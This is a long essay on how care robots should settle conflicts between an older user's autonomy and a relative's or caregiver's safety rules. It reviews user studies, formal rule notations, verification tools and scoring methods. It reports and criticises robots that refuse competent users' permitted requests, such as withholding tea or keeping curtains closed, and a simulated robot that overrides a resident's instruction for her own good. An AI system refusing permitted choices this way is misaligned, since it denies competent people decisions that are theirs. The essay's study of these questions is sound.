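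Zhong and Schmiedel treat this as a conflict between autonomy and safety, and they note that it partly concerns residents who can't make sound decisions. This matters because the caregiver's first reason doesn't apply to a resident who understands the danger. She can largely address the second by telling staff where she is going, so neither reason would justify a rule that nobody may walk back alone.

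Participants mentioned safety more often than autonomy, but they didn't necessarily value it more. Safety came up throughout the journey because a resident might fall at any point, whereas autonomy came up mainly when someone refused to go. When autonomy conflicted directly with care, all the groups put autonomy first.

However, a refusal of therapy is easier to respect than Rosa's request for tea. The robot can respect a refusal by no longer asking, but to grant Rosa's request it has to help her do something a caregiver has forbidden. People who would let a resident skip therapy might still hesitate to have a robot carry the tea.

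Care staff don't always agree with one another. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which caregivers and medical staff considered two dilemmas. The two groups reached similar decisions about an older person who ignored a robot's reminders to take medicine, but they differed over a bathroom camera used to detect falls. Medical staff worried about dignity and about respecting a request to stop filming, while caregivers thought they needed to watch to do their job.

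### Who should control the robot

If Rosa's daughter can change the settings, Rosa may feel less in control even on days when the robot does everything she asks. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, investigated this feeling with 21 people recruited at an American university. *Sense of agency* means feeling in control of one's actions and their consequences. Participants watched a video of a Stretch robot, read about four ways of controlling it, and answered six questions about each on a five-point scale. A statistical model fitted to their answers predicts these scores for someone who hasn't mentioned trusting the outsider involved:

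| How the robot works | Sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself, as the user has taught it | 2.5 |
| It acts by itself, as the manufacturer programmed it | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

The predicted score starts at 3.4. It falls by 2.0 if an outsider programs or steers the robot, but by only about 0.9 if the robot acts by itself. When both are true, the total drop is 1.0 smaller than the sum of the two, because they overlap. Trust in the remote professional raised the predicted score substantially, to 2.6, about the same as for a robot the user had taught.

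This suggests that Rosa could feel in control of a robot that made tea without her guidance, as long as she had decided how it should behave. A setting her daughter chose might bother her more than the automation. But the outsiders in the study were a manufacturer and a hired operator, and Rosa may trust her daughter more than she would trust either of them, or resent her interference more.

Participants also ranked the four robots for tasks with different risks. They mostly liked robots that acted by themselves for watering plants or collecting the mail, but overwhelmingly preferred to steer the robot when it was fetching their own prescribed medicine after surgery or preparing a snack for a child with allergies. Caregivers, too, often want more control for themselves when the danger is greater, which helps explain why telling Rosa and her daughter that the tea is risky won't end their argument.

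All the participants were aged between 18 and 34, and they rated descriptions. People who have never had to eat with a robotic arm may find the idea of steering one more attractive than people who have. Yang and colleagues recommend further work with physically disabled people. Some evidence suggests that older people also want to keep decisions for themselves. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) cites earlier research in which many preferred software agents that let them decide whether to use a function.

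Care staff tend to think that rank should decide who controls a robot. For *Designing for Caregiving*, Stegner and Mutlu (2022) worked with seven caregivers at a senior living facility in the American Midwest, observing shifts and interviewing five of the staff about robots that might help them. All but one thought that a robot should follow a hierarchy of authority. One suggested that a nurse manager should program its priorities. She also wanted staff to check that meals met residents' prescribed diets, such as "thickened" liquids.

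Her proposal would protect Rosa from getting somebody else's cup by mistake. It doesn't cover what should happen when Rosa knows which cup is hers and asks for the other one. For a similar case, in which a diabetic resident asks for candy, Stegner and Mutlu recommend that the robot tell the resident it has to check with a caregiver, and suggest it could also ask how to handle such requests in future.

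The researchers observed that caregivers in the assisted living section moved constantly between residents and sometimes left one halfway through a task to answer another's call. Caregivers put toileting ahead of smaller jobs such as delivering ice water, although one of them said that small things were "super important" to residents. If the robot had to ask permission, Rosa would again have to wait for a caregiver before getting her tea. Asking about future requests would shorten the wait, but a caregiver would still be making a decision that belongs to Rosa. The staff could instead discuss the risk with her once, record her decision and let the robot act on it.

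Relatives sometimes want a robot to exercise authority that they find painful to exercise themselves. In *Assistive robots for the social management of health*, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2020) describe research by Moharana and colleagues with people caring for someone with dementia, mostly spouses and close relatives. Because of their attachment, the caregivers found it hard to restrict the person's freedom. They wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party and make the person take medicine, exercise or stop eating unhealthy food.

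Rosa's daughter might recognise the wish. But having a robot enforce her rule still puts her decision above Rosa's, and only spares her the argument. Dementia may sometimes justify that if the person can no longer make the decision, but Rosa can.

Older people will accept some pressure from a machine when they choose its purpose. In *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults*, Antony, Jeon and colleagues (2025) asked 13 people aged 66 to 84, all living independently, to design small robots that move around on their clothes. They imagined one that warned of kerbs and tree roots more insistently as the wearer got closer, and another that used casino-style flashing lights and sounds to nudge its wearer through physiotherapy. Nobody else was imposing these robots on them, and they might have tired of the casino sounds with regular use.

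### How people judge refusals and reports

*Moral Psychology of Nursing Robots* (2023), by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, reports experiments with more than 2,000 people on a more extreme conflict. Participants read about a doctor who orders a nurse, either a human or a robot, to medicate an unwilling patient by force. They were more accepting of nurses who respected the patient's refusal than of nurses who followed the order, and they objected more to force when a robot used it. This counts against the idea that a robot is blameless if it only follows a clinician's orders. Forcibly medicating someone is much worse than withholding tea, though, so the results don't show how the same people would judge Rosa's robot.

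The wording of a refusal also affects how people see the robot. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Ryan Blake Jackson, Ruchen Wen and Tom Williams argue that a robot should refuse more bluntly the more serious the wrong it is asked to commit. In their experiment, responses that didn't match the seriousness of the request made the robot less likeable and could make it seem too polite or too harsh. A robot can bluntly refuse to carry boiling water past a child, but the same bluntness would insult a competent user who had only asked for a drink that might harm her.

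A robot's wording can also change how people see the patient. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe an experiment they ran with Akerman, in which participants read about a robot summarising a patient's progress for a healthcare provider. One version emphasised how well the patient had complied with the treatment plan, while the other emphasised the patient's choices and difficulties. Participants who read the second version thought the patient was more competent, honest and self-disciplined. The researchers found the same effect in stories about dieting, dance lessons and job training.

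If Rosa has agreed to a monthly report, its wording matters. "Broke the thin-drinks rule four times" and "chose ordinary tea four times after hearing the risk" could describe the same month. The first might lead a busy clinician to doubt her judgement, even though the second gives better evidence about it.

### What changed when the robot was real

People may change their minds once a robot is in the room. In *Situated Participatory Design*, Stegner, Senft and Mutlu (2023) took a Stretch robot to a senior living facility, where nine residents aged 77 to 94 each spent about an hour helping to design a task for the robot and then trying it. The robot returned on two other days and did the task with no researchers in the room, although two were secretly operating it from outside.

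One resident had been curious about the robot and smiled when it came in, but became so distressed as it moved around that they left the study. Most of the others changed their designs considerably. One wanted mail delivered in silence but couldn't see what the slow-moving robot was doing, so they asked for spoken updates and later wanted it to hold conversations. Another first asked for a morning newspaper, which arrived late, and then for ice for an afternoon cocktail. The robot brought the ice, and the resident called the experience "wonderful".

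Caregivers can also be wrong about what users will want. In the ACCOMPANY groups, both paid and unpaid caregivers expected older people to have trouble accepting a robot, but the older participants often didn't question its presence and instead talked about what they would and wouldn't like it to do. Rosa's daughter should be cautious about assuming that her mother would either welcome or hate a strict robot.

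Stegner and colleagues then interviewed three caregivers. All of them wanted some supervision over the robot and thought residents should be able to make requests. They worried about requests that could cause harm, such as asking for food that interacts with a resident's medicine. One described balancing safety against dignity and choice as an "ethical question".

The real robot was never in that situation, because nobody had forbidden the cocktail. The study shows that people revise their ideas about a robot's manner and tasks after only a few encounters, but not how they react when it refuses a request. People might approve of a gentle refusal in a story but feel differently when they are thirsty, or insist on obedience but be glad of one reminder. The residents were also volunteers from a single facility, which probably made them more open to robots than their neighbours.

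This is a good reason not to treat what Rosa says on the first day as final. She could choose how the robot warns her, live with that for two weeks, and then choose again. Her daughter's first answer may not be final either, since she might worry less after seeing how the robot monitors Rosa's posture while Rosa drinks.

### Where the groups agree and differ

The most common view across these studies is that a robot, or preferably a person, may try to persuade a competent user but should eventually give way. It appears in the ACCOMPANY groups, in the interviews about therapy and in the poll respondent's description of a robot that objects before obeying. People make exceptions when a delay could quickly make things worse, such as when someone is lying on the floor or might get lost, but the danger from Rosa's tea is rarely that urgent.

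Older people and staff differ most over what should happen when persuasion fails. Older people would usually let the user decide, while staff want to be told, to check, or to keep some authority over the robot. In the nursing home interviews, residents associated respect with recognising their rights, whereas two relatives thought the robot should politely show some authority.

Caregivers and older participants may disagree partly because they picture different people. A caregiver who hears "resident" may think of somebody who got lost last week, while an older participant probably thinks of herself. If they discussed each person separately, they might agree about both. Some disagreement would probably remain, because staff also have to answer for the consequences and divide their time among many residents.

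### Why a majority cannot decide for Rosa

Vanderelst and Willems think researchers should choose a robot's rules by asking patients, families and health professionals. If most respondents agreed, they say, it might be possible to design a robot whose ethical behaviour follows that consensus. If opinions varied widely, users might need to adjust their robots substantially. They have a good point that these groups should have a say, since academics, engineers and lawmakers otherwise make these decisions among themselves.

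Even if most older people agreed on a rule, each person would still need to be able to adjust it. Suppose 95% of them wanted their robots to refuse any drink that a clinician had advised against. They could switch that rule on for themselves without imposing it on Rosa, because her tea would not make their drinks any less safe. Their preference is also weak evidence about what is good for her, since their lungs are different from hers and they may not care about tea.

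Majority support would be an equally poor basis for Rosa's claim. Most respondents to the Open Roboethics poll would let a patient's own robot bring the forbidden drink at least sometimes, but there was no such majority when someone else owned the robot. If Rosa's claim depended on their support, her daughter could defeat it by buying the robot. A poll can't establish what Rosa is owed, because that depends on her being able to decide and on the risk being mainly hers.

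Opinion should count for more when people share the consequences. Residents of a care home could reasonably vote on whether robots may carry hot drinks through a crowded corridor, or on whose requests a shared robot should answer first. Surveys can also help a company choose the settings for a new user who hasn't yet expressed a preference. People in all the ACCOMPANY groups wanted help to come after a serious fall, so it makes sense to deliver the robot with its fall alert switched on. The company has no comparable reason to deliver it with "no thin drinks" switched on, because it can ask Rosa whether she wants that rule.

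## Writing the policy as rules and verifying it

Once Rosa has told the company that she doesn't want the "no thin drinks" rule, somebody has to write down what the robot should do instead. A care worker could manage with a few sentences of advice: bring the tea if Rosa understands the risk, get a person if there is real doubt about her capacity, and keep hot drinks away from the grandchild. A robot also needs to know what counts as asking, how long it may take, and what to do when two of these instructions apply at once.

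Engineers have developed a notation for such instructions called *SLEEC rules*, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. A SLEEC rule has the form "when X then do Y, unless Z". The "unless" part, called an *exception clause* (or a defeater in the technical papers), cancels or replaces Y.

### From principles to rules

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how a team can turn broad principles into rules like these. Their running example is ALMI, a project that built a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The robot helps its user cook pasta and calls for help after a fall or a fire.

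The team starts by listing what the robot can sense and do. Ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users then choose the principles that matter, such as autonomy. A robot can't sense autonomy, so they look for a *proxy*, something it can observe instead. For ALMI, one proxy was whether the user assents to an emergency call, which the robot checks by listening for an answer. The team then writes rules in terms of the proxies, checks the rules for mistakes, builds them into the robot and verifies that it follows them. If the team can't complete one of these stages, it should cancel the project, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good outcome.

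For Rosa's robot, the specialist would explain what Rosa needs to understand about thin drinks, a lawyer would add the presumption of capacity, and Rosa would say how much fuss she will put up with. The obvious proxy for an informed choice is that she has told the robot that tea may enter her lungs and that she still wants it. A rule can't be better than its proxies, and this proxy is imperfect because people can repeat a sentence without thinking about it.

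The notation separates *events*, which happen at a particular moment, from *measures*, which the robot can check at any time. Events start with a capital letter and measures with a small one. One of ALMI's rules is:

```
when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
     unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

At mealtime, the robot must notify the user within ten minutes, but if the user is busy, it reminds them later instead. An "otherwise" clause can add a fallback for when the robot misses a deadline.

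### The curtains and the logic of "unless"

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and Arvind, 2022) supplied the example that many later papers use. When a user asks a care robot to open the curtains, it opens them unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed, it keeps them closed and explains why. In a longer version, the robot opens them even then if the user is highly distressed.

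The example is meant to show sensitivity, but it has the same problem as the rule about Rosa's tea. If the user is competent, knows that the neighbours can see in and doesn't mind, keeping the curtains closed to protect her privacy is paternalism. In the longer version, she can get the curtains opened by becoming highly distressed, but not by calmly saying that she doesn't care who sees her.

Earlier work treated "A unless B" as "A or B, or both". This works for a rule with one exception, such as "open the curtains unless the user is undressed", since either the curtains open or the user is undressed. Assadi and Inverardi (2026) argue in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* that it leads to inconsistency when a rule has two exceptions, because people can combine the exceptions in two ways that aren't equivalent.

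Let *p* mean that the curtains open, *q* that the user is undressed, and *r* that she is highly distressed. One reading of the rule is *p* or *q* or *r*. The second is (*p* or *q*) and (*p* or *r*). Suppose a dressed but highly distressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, and it leaves them closed. Then *p* and *q* are false and *r* is true, so the robot has obeyed the rule on the first reading and broken it on the second.

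Assadi and Inverardi therefore replace "unless" with an explicit chain of conditions. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains. If she is undressed but not highly distressed, it keeps them closed. Otherwise, it opens them. An engineer has to rewrite the conditions as well as the connecting words, because if "the user asks" stayed as the first condition, the robot would open the curtains every time she asked and never check the exceptions.

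### Rosa's tea as a rule set

A small rule set for Rosa might look like this:

```
R1  when TeaRequested then ExplainRisk within 1 minute
         unless riskAcknowledged then BringTea within 10 minutes
         unless capacityInDoubt then CallNamedPerson within 1 minute
         unless childInPath then AnnounceDelay within 1 minute

R2  when ChildEntersPath then not MoveHotDrink within 1 minute
```

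`TeaRequested` occurs when Rosa asks for ordinary tea. It occurs again if one of the measures changes while she is waiting, so she doesn't have to ask again once the child has moved. `riskAcknowledged` becomes true when she has heard the risk and still wants the tea. It stays true until the next review, so the robot doesn't repeat the warning every afternoon. `capacityInDoubt` is false unless the robot has noticed a specific sign, such as Rosa denying that she had a stroke. R2 covers a child who runs in after the robot has set off.

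The meaning of R1 depends on how the software treats a list of exceptions. In the notation that Calinescu and colleagues use, the last exception that applies overrides the others. If Rosa has acknowledged the risk, nobody doubts her capacity, and the grandchild is on the floor, the exception about the child applies and the robot announces a delay.

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) read exceptions differently in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, so that a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply too. The robot would then stop after finding that Rosa's capacity is not in doubt, and carry the hot tea past the child. One of their own rules has the same weakness. At mealtime their robot reminds a patient to eat, unless the patient is asleep, unless the patient is in a particular stage of sleep, unless the patient is at risk of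 dangerously low blood sugar, in which case it alerts a nurse. A patient who was at risk but awake would get only the reminder.

An explicit chain of conditions avoids the ambiguity. If a child is in the path, the robot announces a delay. Otherwise, if Rosa's capacity is in doubt, the robot calls the person she has named. Otherwise, if she hasn't acknowledged the risk, the robot explains it. In any other case, it brings the tea. Anyone in the household could read these rules and agree on what the robot will do.

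### The daughter's prohibition

Suppose the daughter now adds her rule to the set:

```
D1  when TeaRequested then not BringTea within 24 hours
```

R1 uses three measures, each either true or false, so there are eight possible situations when Rosa asks for tea. In seven of them R1 doesn't require tea, so the robot can obey both R1 and D1. The rules conflict only when Rosa has acknowledged the risk, her capacity isn't in doubt and no child is in the path. In that case, if she asks at three o'clock, R1 requires tea by ten past three, and D1 forbids it until three o'clock the next day.

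The daughter's rule conflicts with the policy only when Rosa is competent and informed and nobody else is in danger, which is exactly when the rule has no authority over her. A tester who tried only a few of the other situations would have missed the conflict.

The obvious repair is to give D1 an exception:

```
D1  when TeaRequested then not BringTea within 24 hours
         unless (riskAcknowledged and (not capacityInDoubt))
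```

This fails the first time Rosa uses it. At 3:00 she asks for tea and hasn't yet acknowledged the risk, so D1 starts a 24-hour ban. The robot explains the risk, and at 3:01 she says that she understands and still wants the tea. R1 now requires tea by 3:11, but the ban is still running. Shortening the ban to five minutes solves this, because the robot can bring the tea between 3:05 and 3:11. The daughter's rule is then useful because it delays the tea while the robot explains the risk or phones someone.

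Two of ALMI's rules could conflict in a similar way. One required the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm, and the other forbade it to call for several minutes if a user had fallen and didn't want help. If the alarm went off soon after such a fall, the robot couldn't obey both. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute.

### How software finds these problems

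People miss clashes like these because whether rules clash depends on the order and timing of events. A *satisfiability checker* is a program that takes a set of logical statements and either finds a case in which they are all true or proves that none exists. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) turn SLEEC rules into such statements in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. They first move each exception into the condition, so that "open the curtains unless underdressed" becomes "if the user is not underdressed, open the curtains". The checker then searches through possible histories, each a sequence of events with their times and the values of all measures.

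Engineers can look for several kinds of mistake by changing what they ask the checker to find:

| Problem | What the checker searches for | Result that reveals the problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A way to continue from a given situation without breaking any rule | None exists | R1 and the daughter's original ban |
| Redundancy | A history that breaks one rule and obeys all the others | None exists | A new rule to announce a delay within five minutes if a child is in the path, since R1 already requires it within one |
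| Over-restriction | A history that achieves a stated purpose and obeys every rule | None exists | Rosa can never have tea within a quarter of an hour of asking |
| Insufficiency | A history in which something unwanted happens although the robot obeys every rule | One exists | The robot brings tea while it is still waiting for someone to assess Rosa |

The last example applies to Rosa's repaired rules. If the doubt about her capacity lasts, the ban still runs out after five minutes, and nothing then forbids the robot from bringing the tea. R1 requires a phone call in this situation but doesn't forbid the tea. One solution is for `TeaRequested` to occur again every four minutes while the doubt lasts, which would renew both the ban and the phone call.

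The checker treats all terms as unrelated, so it can miss a conflict that a person would notice. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give the example of a robot that must mute its notifications and send the user a warning when its battery is low. They had a language model suggest how the terms are related, used a program to remove suggestions that contradicted one another, and asked people to check the rest.

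For Rosa's rules, the checker must likewise be given the fact that bringing tea involves moving a hot drink, which a person would already know. It can then find that if the grandchild keeps running in and out, R2 stops the robot repeatedly until the robot misses R1's ten-minute deadline. A designer might solve this by adding a fallback to R1, "otherwise AnnounceDelay within 1 minute". This would also cover doubts about Rosa's capacity that arise while the kettle is boiling.

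But this fallback would also have hidden the conflict with the daughter's original ban. The robot could obey both rules by stalling, announcing a delay every time Rosa asked and never bringing the tea. The checker would report no conflict, and would find the problem only if somebody had listed Rosa's tea among the purposes that the rules must leave possible.

ALMI's rules were over-restrictive in a more dangerous way. The robot could not call for help without the user's assent, which an unconscious person can't give. Calinescu and colleagues added a measure for whether the user is responsive, so the robot now has to be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise a reply. `riskAcknowledged` could cause a milder version of this problem. If the robot accepts only spoken answers and can't make out Rosa's voice when she has a cold, it will keep explaining the risk and never bring the tea. A button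 for acknowledging the risk would help.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues tried their checker on nine case studies, including assistive robots and forestry drones, and found 62 problems in 233 rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the tool, puts the number of problems at 40. By either count, people who write rules carefully still make many mistakes. The eight people who wrote the rules took part as experts in fields such as law, ethics, medicine and engineering, and none took part as a user.

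Early reports from the tool were hard to read because they listed every measure at every moment, when people needed only one to three measures to understand a conflict. Kolyakov and colleagues cut more than 80% of these values. In a small test, all four participants resolved problems faster with the new reports, though the new version also completed rule names as they typed. Rosa and her daughter have to settle the conflict themselves, so they need reports they can understand. A company could run the check whenever someone changed the settings, and show them both any situation where the new rule conflicts with Rosa's wishes.

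The checker can't show which rule they should change. Weakening R1 until Rosa never got her tea would remove the conflict just as well as weakening D1. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025) treat putting safety above autonomy as a choice that needs a moral defence.

### Checking the robot's design

Even if the rules are consistent, the robot may not follow them. To check, engineers model the states it can be in and what moves it from one to another. A *model checker* then explores the sequences of events that the model allows. If one breaks a rule, the program prints it as a *counterexample*.

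Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design for ALMI in which the engineers had accidentally given the robot's current task priority over an emergency. The rule required a call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, provided the person assented. The counterexample, in which time passes in steps of a minute, runs as follows:

1. It is mealtime, the user isn't busy, and the robot tells them so.
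2. A minute later the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls.
3. Three minutes pass before the robot abandons the ingredients.
4. Two more minutes pass. The user assents, and the robot calls emergency support.

The call comes five minutes after the fall, a minute too late. Each part of this behaviour looks sensible, and the robot would probably have passed a test in which the user fell while it was idle. The engineers now know to let the robot abandon the pasta sooner.

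The model checker examines a model, so the physical robot may still behave differently. Tools can generate the robot's code from the verified model, which removes one source of mistakes, but they can't guarantee that the gripper lets go of the packet.

### Enforcing rules while the robot works

A *runtime enforcer* is software that monitors a robot as it runs and intervenes when a rule applies. The one De Sanctis and colleagues built turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the user is not exercising", works out what the rules require, and sends the robot tasks that override its existing plan.

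They wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that supports people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre, then tested the enforcer on 750 random combinations of conditions. It chose the required action every time, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. The rule engine's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses but stayed small for rule sets of a realistic size.

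The conditions in this test were simulated, so the result doesn't show that a robot can tell whether a patient is tired or in pain. Because the expected answers and the enforcer used the same reading of "unless", the test could not reveal any problem with that reading. De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, though the prototype did not yet handle time limits.

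Two of the nine rules cover situations similar to Rosa's. If a patient asks for food between meals, the robot explains why they can't eat now, unless their blood sugar is low. If a patient wants something outside the diet at mealtime, the robot explains why they should keep to the diet and delivers the planned meal. It offers a different approved food only if the patient's exercise results allow it or the patient is particularly distressed.

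De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge in their table that these rules count against autonomy and dignity, but the rules make no exception for a competent patient who understands the risk and still wants the biscuit. As with the curtains, a patient can get more by being upset than by making a calm, informed request, which is a bad lesson to teach people who depend on a robot. Four researchers who had all published on SLEEC rules reviewed the set, and their suggestions improved it, but a patient might have asked about the missing exception.

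The enforcer can also load new rules without changes to the rest of the robot's software. This would be convenient for Rosa if she changed her mind about a safeguard, as long as nobody could use it to restore "no thin drinks" without her agreement.

### Adding up scores

Rules aren't the only way to arbitrate. A designer could instead give each action a score for each value, multiply the scores by weights, and have the robot choose the action with the highest total. With two values, the formula is:

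Total = *w* × autonomy + (1 − *w*) × safety

Here *w* is the weight on autonomy, between 0 and 1. Ramanayake and Nallur (2023), in *Implementing Pro-Social Rule Bending in an Elder-Care Robot Environment*, score a robot's respect for autonomy as 1 if it obeys an instruction and −0.7 if it disobeys. Suppose bringing the tea scores −0.9 for safety and withholding it scores 0.8. The totals are then:

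| Weight on autonomy | Bring the tea | Withhold the tea | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.069 | 0.035 | Brings it |
| 0.49 | 0.031 | 0.065 | Withholds it |

Whether Rosa gets her tea depends on whether the weight is 0.49 or 0.51, and nobody could give her a good reason for choosing one over the other. The formula treats her authority over her own risks as a quantity that enough danger can outweigh, so better measurements wouldn't solve the problem. Scores are better suited to choices that Rosa has left to the robot, such as whether to take the shorter or the smoother route.

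### A robot that bends rules

Ramanayake and Nallur used scores in a more complicated design, which they tested in simulation. A robot follows an older resident to record daily activities, and the resident tells it not to enter the bathroom. Bathroom visits last ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five. If the resident stays much longer, the robot can stay outside, go in, or go to its charging station.

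The researchers compared three robots on a grid of 13 by 13 squares. One always obeyed its rules, including the resident's instruction. Another added up scores for autonomy, wellbeing and its own availability. The third normally obeyed the rules but could break one if similar past cases suggested that this was acceptable and it fitted the robot's "character". An experienced care practitioner had checked the collection of past cases. The researchers set the character to 9 for wellbeing and 3 each for autonomy and availability. Times in the table run from the start of each simulation.

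| Situation | Obeys rules | Adds up scores | Bends rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary visit | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| The resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in after about 135 minutes | Goes in after about 21 minutes |
| The resident takes 20 minutes but is fine | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in after about 21 minutes |
| The resident has had emergencies before | Stays out | Goes in after 41 minutes | Goes in after about 11 minutes |
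| The robot's battery is low | Goes to charge | Leaves to charge as soon as it needs to | Stays close until it has to charge, then checks |

The rule-bending robot did best when the resident never came out, since the other robots would have raised the alarm very late or not at all. But when the resident was just slow, it went in and gained nothing, as Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge. The same policy produces both results because at 21 minutes the robot can't tell whether the resident is slow or won't come out.

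Knocking would have let the robot find out, but none of the robots could knock or call through the door. If they could, an ordinary rule would handle most of the problem: stay out for the first 15 minutes of a visit, then knock, and go in if there is no answer. The rule-following robot failed mainly because its rules lacked an exception.

No rule set will have every exception it needs, so a robot that can notice an unusual case can be useful. The danger for Rosa is that it could override her own instructions. In the simulation the robot did this to the resident for the resident's own good, and Ramanayake and Nallur leave the character settings to whoever is authorised to set up the robot. If Rosa's daughter chose 9 for wellbeing and 3 for autonomy, she would be imposing "no thin drinks" in a form that is much harder to spot. A safer robot would ask Rosa about an unfamiliar case, or call someone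 if she didn't answer, and the company could then add the missing exception.

### Weighing arguments

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for handling disagreements between a care recipient and a caregiver. The robot gives older people physical tests to measure frailty. If a test goes wrong, one person may want to repeat it while the other doesn't, and the robot has to decide whether to repeat it.

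Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1 and can support or attack other arguments, including the two options. To find the strength of an argument, the robot first adds up the strengths of its supporters and subtracts those of its attackers. Call the result *E* and the base score *b*. The final strength is then:

- *b* + (1 − *b*) × *E*² / (1 + *E*²) if *E* is above zero
- *b* − *b* × *E*² / (1 + *E*²) if *E* is zero or below

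In one example, every base score is 0.5. The caregiver gives two arguments for repeating the test: the robot's measurements are sometimes wrong, and people deserve a second chance. The care recipient gives one argument against, that they are short of time. For "repeat", *E* is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and *E*² / (1 + *E*²) is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. The strength of "repeat" is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. "Don't repeat" has an *E* of −0.5 and a strength of 0.4, so the robot plans to repeat the test.

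Then the care recipient loses balance. This activates an argument against repeating, based on the risk of falling, with a strength of 0.6. For "repeat", *E* is now 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which gives a strength of 0.495. The alternative has a strength of 0.505, so the robot switches to it.

The method improves on a single weighted total because people can see which argument made the difference, dispute it, or add a new one. But it would put Rosa at a disadvantage. Suppose she argues that she knows the risk and wants the tea, while her daughter and the specialist each argue that the tea could give her pneumonia. By the same arithmetic, "bring the tea" gets 0.4 and "withhold it" gets 0.6. The formula counts the two objections separately, even though they rest on the same fact. Rosa could tie the scores by adding a second reason, but the same objection from another relative would put her behind again.

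Civit and colleagues warn that giving caregivers' arguments higher base scores could favour caregivers at the expense of the care recipient's autonomy. Equal scores don't prevent this. With all base scores at 0.5, the team ran every combination of arguments in which the care recipient wanted to repeat a test, the caregiver didn't, and the robot had detected a possible risk of falling. The robot chose to repeat the test in none of the 120 combinations, though a few ended in a tie.

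This is a reasonable way to settle questions that both people have a say in, such as whether the caregiver has time for another test this morning. But the choice of tea is Rosa's, so her daughter's arguments should be presented to her as advice.

### What verification proves

A successful check proves that a design follows its rules, given certain assumptions about the world, but not that the rules are the right ones. For example, it can prove that no sequence of events in the model leads the robot to carry a hot drink past a detected child, which no amount of ordinary testing could.

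*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much judgement goes into writing formal rules for a robot that helps people dress. The researchers began with 146 requirements in ordinary English, which three of them had helped derive from an analysis of what could go wrong. They rewrote these in the structured notation of FRET, a NASA tool. Splitting the requirements that contained several and removing duplicates left 117. About 70% of these used "immediately" or "before". For example, the robot must stop immediately if it loses track of the user, and must run a check before it confirms that it has found the right garment.

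The researchers had to turn English words such as "timely" into numbers. With advice from a specialist in robot-assisted dressing, they set one use of "timely" to 30 seconds and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions to a probability of at least 0.9. Taken alone, that figure would let the robot miss up to one potential collision in ten. People can at least see the number and object to it, since the software can't judge whether it is acceptable.

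The tool also found that one requirement, which had the robot confirm an ambiguous command immediately, conflicted with others that had it use several ways of communicating first. Some checks ran out of time, and others failed because nobody had specified how the robot starts. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that "a syntactically valid formal requirement is not necessarily a correct requirement".

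A list of requirements that starts from hazards is also likely to leave out the harm of a needless refusal, unless the analysts count that as a hazard too. For example, a rule set containing only the daughter's original ban would have no conflicts or redundancy, and a robot that never moved would follow it perfectly. Only the check for over-restriction could reveal the problem, and only if ordinary tea were on the list of purposes, so Rosa should help write that list.

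The proof also assumes that its measures are sound. Someone has to decide when `capacityInDoubt` is true. Assadi and Inverardi explicitly define "dressed" by giving each type of garment a score and setting a threshold of 0.8. A top scores 0.4 and trousers 0.5, so someone wearing both counts as dressed. A similar score for doubts about capacity would be far more contentious. A designer who lowered the threshold for risky requests would also bring back the sliding scale of competence without anyone having agreed to it.

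Even a good detector can be wrong in most of the cases where it makes the robot hold back the tea. Suppose there is real doubt about capacity in 20 of every 1,000 requests for tea, and the detector is right 95% of the time, whether or not there is real doubt. It would catch 19 of the 20 and miss one, so the robot would bring tea to a person who might not be able to decide. It would also raise a false alarm in 49 of the other 980 requests, so 49 of the 68 times the robot held back the tea and phoned someone would be mistakes. The robot would have followed every rule in all 1,000 cases, so the company would have to test the detector on people's actual requests and answers to find out how often it is wrong.

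## Training a model to follow the policy and testing it

The rules for Rosa's tea depend on an event called `TeaRequested`, but Rosa won't use that phrase. She might say "a proper one today, please" or "I'll have what my sister's having". She might ask for an ice lolly. Few people would call that a drink, but it melts in the mouth into the thin liquid her specialist worries about. The robot has to recognise that the daughter's rule covers these requests, and work out whether Rosa's decision about tea covers them too. Engineers can't list every phrase in advance, but they can use a language model for this.

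Some robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Such a model may have no step at which `TeaRequested` becomes true. Engineers can still add a runtime enforcer that stops the arm when a hot cup approaches a child, because sensors can detect both. They can't build an equally simple check for whether Rosa has understood a risk, so the company has to train the model to follow the policy and then test whether it does.

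### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their language models to behave. Neither wrote its document for care robots, but a robot maker that builds on one of these models starts with the behaviour the company trained into it.

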